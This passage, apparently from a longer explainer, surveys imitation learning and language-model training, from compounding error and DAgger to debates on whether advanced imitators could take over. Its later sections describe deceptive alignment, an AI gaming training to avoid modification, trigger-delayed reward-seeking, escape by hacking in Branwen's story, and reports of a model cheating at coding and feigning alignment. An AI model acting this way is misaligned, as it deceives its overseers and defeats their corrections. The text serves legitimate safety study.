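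Because the person drove well and stayed in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of steering back from the edge. If the network drifted half a metre to the right, the camera showed a scene unlike anything in its training, and its next steering command could take the van further off course.

Pomerleau solved this by generating the missing examples. Software shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show what the camera would have seen from elsewhere on the road. For each new image, it also changed the steering direction to one that would bring the van back. This works for a road because simple geometry gives both the new picture and the right response. If a kitchen robot grips a plate badly, no such calculation shows what a person would do next.

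### Why the error can grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is a serious mistake. Let ε be the clone's average error rate in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then

cost of clone ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε

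With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the clone could make as many as 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra mistakes on average. One factor of 100 comes from the number of chances to go wrong, since the probability of leaving the demonstrator's path at some point is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The other comes from the mistakes that can follow. The error rate doesn't cover situations the demonstrator never met, so a clone that leaves the path could get as many as 100 steps wrong, which gives 0.1 × 100 = 10.

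Some tasks are this bad. In the worst case, the clone can go wrong only at the first step, does so with probability 0.1, and never recovers. If it is instead equally likely to go wrong at every step, and still never recovers, it gets about 5 steps wrong on average. In either case, a developer who tested the clone on fresh recordings of the demonstrator would measure 99.9% accuracy.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

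*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then does the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains the learner again and repeats the process, so the learner is also trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

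Ignoring a constant, the extra cost is now at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If the expert needs five steps to correct a mistake, the bound is 0.5. But if the mistake sends the car over a cliff, u could be 100, which would make DAgger's guarantee no better than cloning's. The error rate is also now measured in the situations the learner reaches, where the right action may be harder to predict.

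Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. More laps of ordinary human driving didn't improve the clone, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15. They also tried *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A clone of this expert often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position from which the expert never jumped. DAgger added these situations to the training data, and the learner was able to get unstuck.

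The game puts a kart back on the track when it falls off, but a car trained this way would make its mistakes on real roads, where they could cause damage. The expert must also be available throughout training. Physical Intelligence limits the damage with a related method, in which an operator takes over when a robot goes wrong.

### When length stops mattering, and when it matters far more

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that plain cloning can sometimes avoid doing worse as tasks get longer. The developer has to train with log loss, which is −log p at each step, where p is the probability the learner gave to the demonstrator's action. Over a whole drive, these losses add up to −log of the probability that the learner would reproduce the entire drive, so training improves its chance of getting whole drives right. If it reproduces the whole drive 99% of the time, its average penalty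 for bad driving exceeds the demonstrator's by at most 1% of the largest penalty a drive can receive, however many steps the drive has.

This requires a learner that can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. That is realistic when the learner chooses from a list, such as moves in chess or, for a language model, the next piece of a word, but not when it turns a steering wheel. If the demonstrator turns the wheel by 3.20 degrees, the learner might turn it by 3.21, and it will be slightly wrong at every step.

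Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such tiny differences can grow exponentially. In their worst case, running the learned policy for T steps gives an error at least proportional to the training error times 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances die away if left alone.

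As a simplified example, suppose a van's distance from the centre line halves at each step when nobody steers. The expert steers back by 0.6 of the distance, which leaves 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 of it, so the van is almost back in the centre. In a second van, with the steering linkage reversed, the same command leaves 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 of the distance. If this is repeated at every step, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to more than a metre after 100 steps. An expert in the second van would steer the other way, but the recordings may not show which van the learner is in. The learner would be safe in both vans if it didn't steer at all. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by constructing tasks where doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly.

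The result covers any method that learns only from recordings, including IRL, provided that it produces a simple policy. "Simple" means that the action depends only on the current state, varies smoothly with it, and has the same amount of randomness in every state. Two popular techniques in robotics don't meet these conditions. In action chunking, the robot chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without observing the state in between, which gives a stable system time to settle before the robot can overcorrect. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually refining random noise, and its randomness can differ from one state to another.

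Developers usually justify diffusion policies on the grounds that demonstrators may do a task in several ways. In simulations of one of the difficult systems, these policies also helped when the expert did the task in only one way. Plain cloning built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and having it output actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. A controller that sent random commands had larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it ended up with smaller errors than every trained policy.

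If the system may be unstable, neither technique helps in the worst case, but better data still can. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain cloning has limited compounding error when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both chunking and demonstrations that include deliberate exploration, since a better learning procedure alone can't remove the exponential growth.

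### The brake light

A clone can also predict the demonstrator's actions accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network is given a view of the road and the dashboard, and another is given the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well.

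In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every image where the driver is braking, so the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts braking very well. The rule is also easier to learn than recognising a pedestrian. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on may never brake.

Tests on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking there too. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one network could see the car's past positions and another couldn't:

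| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrator better but drove worse. The collision figures have wide margins of error, but that network did worse on every measure of driving. A likely explanation is that a car's past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing.

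Pomerleau had already encountered a similar problem. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned to drive on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back. The edges of the road were hard to see, so the network had relied on the ditch, which was now on its left.

To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 subsets, each a different guess about what the demonstrator responds to. They then look for situations where the guesses lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do there. In the car example, they could ask what to do when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. When no expert is available, the system can try out the guesses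 and compare the rewards. In their experiments, the version with an expert used far fewer queries than DAgger.

*GABRIL* (2025) trains the network to take account of where the demonstrator was looking, which ordinary recordings leave out. In the car, the demonstrator would be looking at the pedestrian rather than the dashboard.

These remedies haven't solved the problem for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases in which general-purpose robot policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction. Models that take both images and language as input often behave much the same when someone rewords their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix or expensive expert help, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Researchers also disagree about whether to call this causal confusion or ordinary distribution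 shift. In one of the paper's examples, more data wouldn't help under either name, because part of a network can match its training target perfectly by copying one of its own inputs.

### When the robot can't do what the person did

So far, the learner could in principle reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers what happens when it can't. Christiano sees the appeal of an AI that copies its user, because it won't plan to take over the world unless the user would, although whether this holds for a very capable imitator is a separate question. He objects that this is guaranteed only if the copy is exact.

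Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. It then matches what the person does in 5% of attempts, whereas the person never takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks. One such definition uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one pattern of behaviour is from another. The divergence from robot to person is log 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly.

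The owner wants slow, successful stacking, which appears in none of the demonstrations. So telling a system to imitate as well as it can isn't enough. The outcome depends on how the system measures the closeness of its behaviour to the demonstrations, and someone has to choose that measure, much as someone has to choose a reward function in RL.

We could instead reward the robot for its results, or for how well a rater thinks it imitates. Christiano considers this sensible, but it brings back the dangers of maximising a score. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, suggests that the demonstrator could adapt to the learner. He imagines a video game in which a program learns to tell human players from an AI player, and the AI learns to fool it. If only humans can collect a certain star, the program may learn to treat any player who collects it as human. The AI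 then chases stars it can't get and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. The human can fix this by playing well without collecting stars. Similarly, the person with the blocks could demonstrate a 10-second stack. This only works if the demonstrator knows what the learner can't do, and in a complicated task a person may find it hard to behave in a way that a machine can copy.

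### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could also hand control back to the demonstrator when it isn't sure what they would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this and proved guarantees for it. Their theory covers a learner that can't start again after a disaster, whereas most earlier theory, including DAgger's, assumes that it can.

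The imitator begins with a set of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It treats a model as plausible if the model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives:

P(imitator takes a) = lowest P(a) among the plausible models

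These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the probability that remains. Suppose the imitator is driving a car towards a junction in fog. One plausible model gives a 90% chance that the demonstrator would brake and a 10% chance that they would drive on, and another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If a third plausible model gives a 100% chance that the demonstrator would brake, the car will drive on only if the demonstrator chooses to.

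Cohen and colleagues prove three main things. If w is the prior probability of the correct model, the chance that the imitator ever stops treating that model as plausible is at most α/w, or 1% if α is a hundredth of w. Questions also become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[ θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The sum can stay finite only if θ shrinks towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely.

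The most important result for safety is that an event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout is also unlikely with the imitator. This theorem holds as long as the correct model remains plausible and the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. It doesn't require a list of bad events or any limit on how bad they are. But the upper limit on the event's probability with the imitator can be much higher than its probability with the demonstrator, and falls slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls.

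In a small test, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantee is far weaker than this performance. The test used 17 possible actions, about 530,000 models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start out equally likely, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum can't have averaged more than about 487. The limit on bad events includes the same huge number, so it is informative only for things the demonstrator would practically never do. Since α has to be smaller than w, the correct model's prior probability, the query limit grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w,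 and halving w multiplies the limit by about 16. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible, but they expect that watching the demonstrator for a while first would often help by raising the correct model's probability.

The amount of computation is also a problem. In the restaurant test, the half a million models are combinations of 12 separate settings with three values each, so the imitator needs to track only 36 probabilities. The general version could use every computer program that runs within a certain time, and the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

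All three guarantees require the initial set of models to include the correct one. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator, but hope that a close approximation would be enough. Without one, the plausible models might all predict an action that the demonstrator would never take, and the imitator would take it without asking.

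## Would a very capable imitator of humans be safe?

Better imitators should make fewer of the small mistakes that compound in a cloned driver. A very capable imitator might still do something terrible on purpose, as some researchers fear an advanced RL agent would. But Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the box-and-camera argument, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that even a highly advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction.

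### Why a takeover would be a bad imitation

They argue that an advanced imitator would not take control of humanity and then let everyone die, because an advanced imitator imitates humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did so would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one.

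Training scores an imitator by the probability it gave to what a person actually did. Seizing power would therefore get it a terrible score, whereas an RL agent that seized its reward signal would get a perfect one.

Training only makes an imitator accurate on average, so it might still occasionally do something a human wouldn't. Suppose it does so at one step in 1,000, independently each time. If taking over the world required 20 such steps in a row, the chance would be 1 in 10⁶⁰. Random errors can crash a car, but a takeover would need something inside the imitator that produced the right errors in the right order. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction, most of which involve a subroutine that takes control of the imitator.

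In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Matthew, agreed with its conclusion but found the argument weak. He pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what a person would do with that ability. He expected that at least 10% of people would want 10 trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, if they could get and spend it. Another commenter replied that someone with 10 million dollars has little reason to take risks for more, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Matthew still thought that imitators would be safe mainly because they wouldn't have godlike powers.

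His objection weakens only half of the argument. We can be fairly confident that most people wouldn't want everyone to die, even if we've never seen anyone with the power to bring it about, but much less confident that they wouldn't make themselves dictator. So the argument is better at ruling out extinction than a takeover, and it is strongest for an imitator about as able as the people it copies.

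### Harm on a human scale

People commit fraud, drive drunk and start wars, and an accurate copy of someone who does these things will do them too. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for an imitator that asks for help doesn't prevent this, so if the demonstrator is often cruel, the imitator can be too.

A developer can choose a kind and careful demonstrator, but a system that learns from millions of people learns to imitate the worst of them as well as the best, and a user may ask for the worst. Copies of an imitated con artist could talk to thousands of victims at once, far more than a human con artist could. Even the claim about extinction is only that very few people would accept it. If one person in a million would, that would be about 8,000 people, and somebody could set out to imitate one of them.

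Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents, such as advanced RL agents, without overly burdening imitators, because they think imitators are less likely to cause extinction. This difference in risk doesn't determine what rules should cover fraud or other misuse.

### A goal inside the predictor

The oldest of the six objections comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which is about oracles. People often told Yudkowsky that an AI that only answered questions wouldn't need any goals. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. It would have to plan what to learn, choose efficient ways to solve problems and pick one from a vast number of possible answers.

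To predict people, an imitator may have to make decisions of its own. For example, predicting the next line of a mathematician's proof might require deciding which approaches to the problem are worth exploring. Suppose a part of the imitator, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, makes these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. According to the objection, most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so a capable subagent would try to get control. It could then, for example, run the prediction on far more computers.

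Accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, which already makes this less plausible. But Cohen and Hutter rely mainly on an argument about what the subagent would believe. To pursue a goal, it needs a model of what its actions lead to, and they compare two:

- **Model N:** its actions affect only the computation that produces the current prediction.
- **Model M:** its actions change the state of a computer on Earth, and can affect the rest of the world through it.

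Both models can include a detailed picture of Earth, since the subagent is helping to predict people who live there. But in Model N, the subagent receives information from Earth and its choices don't affect Earth. Its past choices all changed the computation, and none visibly affected anything else before the computation finished, so Model N fits the past as well as Model M does. Model N is also simpler, because Model M has to specify how each possible choice would alter a particular machine. A subagent that believes Model N has no reason to take over the world, because it thinks it can't affect the world.

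Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs more than a good model of Earth, even though such a model already includes the computer. A model of Earth shows only what happens when the subagent makes the choice it actually makes. To compare options, the subagent must also know what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which requires an extra rule for changing the computer's state in the model.

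The length of that rule matters most, because under the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability. If the rule takes 30 bits, Model M starts out about a billion times less likely than Model N, and evidence that fits both equally well doesn't change that ratio. If a system that has read a great deal about computers can describe the rule in 5 bits, Model M starts out only 32 times less likely.

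The agent with the camera was willing to test an unlikely hypothesis because it had so much to gain. A subagent that cares only about the current prediction would gain almost nothing from such a test. But if it also cared about the next million predictions, even a 1 in 32 chance of improving them could be worth a small loss. So the reply works only if the subagent's goal is short-term and the extra rule is long.

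A computation can also affect its surroundings without sending any output. Yudkowsky points out that a spinning hard drive slightly moves objects outside the room. Cohen and Hutter accept that a subagent might in principle exploit effects like this. But before doing so for the first time, it would have seen no sign that it could, because engineers build computers to follow their specifications whatever program is running.

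The premise about the past fits a system that learns from a fixed archive, where the next example is the same whatever the system predicts. It fits less well when a system acts and sees the results. When a kart-driving system is trained with DAgger, or a robot practises making coffee, the data contain evidence that the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Something like Model M then explains the data better than Model N.

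That still doesn't give the subagent an incentive. If training scores each prediction separately, it doesn't reward an imitator for steering towards situations where the expert is easy to predict. But developers could reward this by accident. Suppose they train ten versions of a driving system, let each one drive, and keep the version that disagrees least often with the expert. That version may have learned to stay on quiet roads, where the expert is easier to predict.

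### Which explanation is simpler?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argues that because human decisions come partly from planning, a good imitator should learn something close to the human planning process, but probably not an exact copy. A person might plan only so far ahead, or stop caring about gains beyond some point. Krueger worries that an imitator that learned to plan without those limits could have reasons to seek power that the person never had.

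Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as one about simplicity, since "do this task in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "do this task as a human would". They reply that an imitator clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to tell the two apart. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well, so a hypothesis that predicts unlimited planning will keep making bad predictions. If it gives each human action a probability of 50% where the correct hypothesis gives 90%, then after 100 actions its probability relative to the correct one will have fallen by a factor of more than 10²⁵.

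This is convincing wherever the two hypotheses predict different things. But the recordings include nobody who had a real chance to take over the world, which is when the difference would matter most. Smaller errors could also remain, such as human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal, though such a planner would be no more powerful than a person. Krueger concedes that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, and says he is very unsure how much the problem matters. A commenter on his post expects subtler problems than a misread planning process, and suggests that a second system, at least as capable as the imitator and with access to its internal states, could detect a plan that the person wouldn't have made.

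In 2016, Paul Christiano raised a much stranger objection. An ideal predictor would consider every computer program that could have produced its data, and give more weight to shorter programs. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life might evolve in some of them. These beings might guess that somebody was using their universe to make predictions, and make its output match the record of human behaviour. Once the predictor gave that program enough weight, they could insert a false prediction when it would help them gain power in our world.

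Cohen and Hutter reply that a shorter program could do without the simulated beings. The beings would have to choose which record to send by sampling from worlds that are important and easy to exploit, and a program could take the same sample directly. The two sides also disagree about whether the beings could control the output. In the discussion under Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Cohen gave an example with 80 output instructions, each of which could be any of three kinds. The beings can't observe which kind each one is, so they face 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possible output rules. Christiano answered that they could ignore the many rules that nobody could control and prepare for many of the others at once.

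Christiano thinks only that his argument might apply to the advanced systems people will build. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but guesses that the danger isn't real in practice. No machine in our universe can run the ideal predictor, and the argument may not carry over to approximations. As with Model M, the answer depends on the relative lengths of descriptions that nobody has written out in full.

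### Good behaviour until training ends

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises the objection that depends most on how training works. It considers a trained system that plans towards its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers are training it for. If the system knows that training will change it when it scores badly, it may behave well just to avoid being changed. The paper calls this deceptive alignment.

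In their example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it goes to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training doesn't change its objective and it can go to B in the last three.

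Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen:

1. The system's objective extends beyond the next training update.
2. The system knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The system expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does.

A system that reads a lot of text could easily meet the second condition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology stocks. Its developers might give it data on current AI to improve its forecasts, and it could use the same data to work out its own situation.

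The first condition is harder for an imitator to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think long-range objectives are most plausible when the training set-up encourages them, for example because an action in one run has permanent effects on later ones. An imitator trained on a fixed archive has no tasks of this kind. Cohen and Hutter add that a subagent can do its job while considering nothing beyond the current computation, which ends before the next update. It doesn't need to regard the updated network as a later version of itself.

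An imitator could still pick up a long-range goal from the people it copies. An employee on probation may behave well until the job is permanent, and a good imitator would learn that people do this. It might then behave well until its training ends. This would be ordinary human deceit, and most people who deceive an employer don't want to destroy humanity.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive subagent could survive training. The network would need a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer, and a fixed "yes" would do this just as well. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent can't prevent this by choosing its answers carefully. Anything other than approval makes the prediction worse and brings a correction, and approval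 gives it no control over how training changes its many parameters.

How fast this would happen depends on the training method. Fitting the data would not change parameters that had no effect on the output, but many methods also shrink every parameter a little at each step. If a method shrinks them by 0.01% per step, an unused parameter keeps about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 100,000.

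A subagent that shares its parameters with the part that predicts humans would be harder to remove, since training has to preserve those parameters. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the subagent might still degrade, as one skill can in a network that learns to identify both the subject of an image and the artist of a piece of music. If developers stop training the network on music, it will gradually get worse at recognising artists as training adapts the shared parameters to images. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how developers design the network.

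Hubinger and colleagues expect that once a system acts only to pass its training, its hidden objective will stop affecting what it does, so training will do little to change that objective. But they allow that random drift and penalties on complexity could still change it, and Cohen and Hutter rely in large part on these pressures. The two groups disagree mostly about how strong the pressures are, which experiments on real networks could help settle.

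The Anthropic model that learned to cheat at programming also began pretending to be better aligned than it was. This makes deceptive alignment more plausible for RL systems, but it is weak evidence about pure imitators, because the model began pretending after RL had rewarded it for cheating.

### Systems that only partly imitate

In 2023 Yudkowsky made a related point about imitators, which Cohen and Hutter count as a separate objection. He argued that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. He was surely right, but an imitator can have that ability without using it to act on the world. If it works out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, the result is a plan stored in its memory, and no computers get made unless something sends the emails.

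Developers now often connect AI systems to email and bank accounts, so the plan may well be carried out. A pure imitator's plan will be the kind a person would make, with human limits on its ambition. But if developers then use RL to train the system for results, they may direct the same planning ability towards goals that no person had.

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story about a system of this mixed kind, HQU, which learns both by predicting text and by earning reward. HQU reads about Clippy, a fictional AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own. At first it assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. But the reward Clippy could give itself is so large that HQU's choices shift slightly towards what Clippy would do. HQU treats those choices as evidence that it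 is Clippy, which raises the probability to 0.1%, and it eventually escapes by hacking.

Cohen and Hutter consider a case in which a pure imitator comes to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI. They think this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up deliberately, as happened with ChaosGPT. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would, and a human author can say that a character takes over the world but doesn't know how to do it.

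That is a good reply to the claim that the imitator would succeed, but it doesn't rule out smaller disasters. In Branwen's story, HQU escapes through a standard attack on a badly written website, and many human authors could describe that attack in enough detail for it to work. An imitator that played a villain while connected to the internet could do whatever damage those authors know how to do.

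### How far copies can exceed people

Copies of a scientist could be much more useful than the scientist. A thousand copies that each worked ten times as fast would do 10,000 years of work in a year. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and somebody can check the answers. One hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But copies of one person aren't independent. If the solution needs an idea that the scientist would never have, or if nobody can recognise a correct answer, more copies won't help much.

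The case for safety is also weaker because an imitator could be copied many times and run quickly. No single person has taken control of humanity, but that is little evidence about what a million tireless copies of one person, all wanting the same thing, could do. Matthew's objection would apply more strongly to such a group.

Developers can go further by keeping the system's best attempts and training it to imitate those. Repeating this could make it better than any of the people it first imitated, but each round also makes it less like a copy of a person. Developers need a grader to pick the best attempts, and they will also keep any bad attempts that it passes by mistake. If 1% of attempts solve a problem and another 2% only fool the grader, two thirds of the attempts they keep will be false solutions.

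According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, all the cutting-edge language models of the time were RL agents trained to stay close to a purely predictive model. The argument that imitators are safe applies to that predictive model, and to the finished system only to the extent that it still behaves like a human after RL.

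## Language models: imitation first, reinforcement learning second

A large language model learns first by imitation and then, usually, by RL. Its developers start by training a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge archive, most of which people wrote. This stage, called pretraining, is behavioural cloning. The developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, continuing the same kind of training on a much smaller set of sample conversations in which an assistant answers as they would like it to. In the last stage, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and RL makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

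Pretraining gives a language model the safety properties of an imitator. Its plans are mostly the kind people make, with human limits on their ambition, and it learns what people consider cruel or dishonest. Anthropic's *persona selection model* argues that most human-like behaviour appears by default, so developers don't have to instil it. For example, Claude once promised Anthropic's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, and described the jacket and tie it would be wearing. But the training text also contains swindlers, villains and many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers, and the model learns to predict them too.

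Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to play one of these characters, typically a helpful assistant that refuses to help with crimes. RL can then make the good behaviour more reliable in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, provided that the grader judges the model's responses well.

A later training stage can also undo an earlier one. A few thousand badly chosen demonstrations can make the polite assistant malicious. RL can pull the model away from human aims towards whatever earns reward, as when later checkpoints of o3 sided more and more with their grader. To preserve what the model learned by imitation, developers often penalize it for moving away from the imitator.

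### A price for moving away from the imitator

The usual method is called a KL penalty. Instead of reward alone, RL maximises

score = E[ R(x) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ]

where x is a whole response, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the imitator it started as, called the base model. Both averages run over the responses that π writes, and λ sets the price. The second line is the KL divergence, the same measure by which a robot that stacked blocks slowly was infinitely far from a person who never did. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

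Suppose the base model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, and the grader gives 1 to a flattering answer and 0.5 to any other. A model that always flattered would be log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats from the base model. The policy with the best score multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/λ). This raises flattery from 1% of answers to 2.7% when λ is 0.5, and to 60% when λ is 0.1.

If the base model never flattered anyone, the odds of flattery would stay at zero whatever the size of the penalty. This property makes KL divergence attractive for safety, and Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, a well-known alternative, lacks it. A limit on total variation distance lets the agent move a small share of its probability to any behaviour, including one the base model would never show. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even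 if the reference is a perfectly trustworthy person. This defeats the purpose of the limit, which developers add when they don't trust the behaviour that maximises reward.

### How uncertainty leaves room for the optimiser

The penalty measures the distance to an imitator, but developers care about the distance to the people it imitates. For example, real accountants might never empty a client's account, while the imitator and the policy trained with RL both do so with a probability of 1%. The policy is then 0 nats from the imitator, and the accountants are only 0.01 nats from the imitator. But the policy is infinitely far from the accountants, because it sometimes does something they never do.

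We can't rely on pretraining to close this gap. It teaches the imitator to give a high probability to what people did, but penalises it very little for leaving 1% for things they never do. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator should leave some probability for those things, because it has too little data to rule them out. This does little harm while the imitator is only predicting, but it becomes a problem when an optimiser searches the leftover probability for something that scores well.

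The imitator updates its predictions based on recent actions, so after a few strange actions that follow a simple pattern, it predicts more of the same. The rest of the pattern then adds almost nothing to the penalty, even over a long task. If each of 1,000 strange actions instead kept a probability of 1%, the total penalty would be 4,600 nats.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that gives every possible program a weight, halving it for each extra bit of length. If one program predicts a kitchen's owner well, a slightly longer one can behave like the owner until the first time it snows in June, and then do whatever brings the most reward. The two make identical predictions until it snows, so no amount of earlier data about the owner can separate them. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the longer program keeps at least 1/2⁵⁰ of the shorter one's weight.

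When the snow comes, an agent can switch to the reward-maximising plan for the rest of its life and incur a total penalty of at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.000035 nats per action, which a developer watching the average might not notice. The extra instructions have to describe the event, the reward and a method of searching for good plans. They also have to include a number that depends on the predictor and on how much reward the agent is aiming for, and the length of that number is harder to judge.

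More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, so the agent needs a more complicated one as its cue. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. The simplest event still to come does get more complicated with experience, but they prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem in practice, since new road conditions keep turning up however much driving they record.

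No computer can run the ideal predictor. The theorem also shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. A policy that waits for snow in June earns no extra reward before then, so ordinary trial and error gives it no extra reinforcement. An agent that plans ahead wouldn't need that reinforcement. The result is alarming only if the plans that bring the most reward are harmful, which is the conclusion of the argument about the box and the camera for very capable agents.

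### A teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model leaves this kind of room by training one to play a teacher in a written conversation. They started from Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, and used the untrained base model to write the student's lines. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

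The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as developers of language models had done. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a limit on total KL divergence for the episode, and trained some agents with a limit of 10 nats and others with 20.

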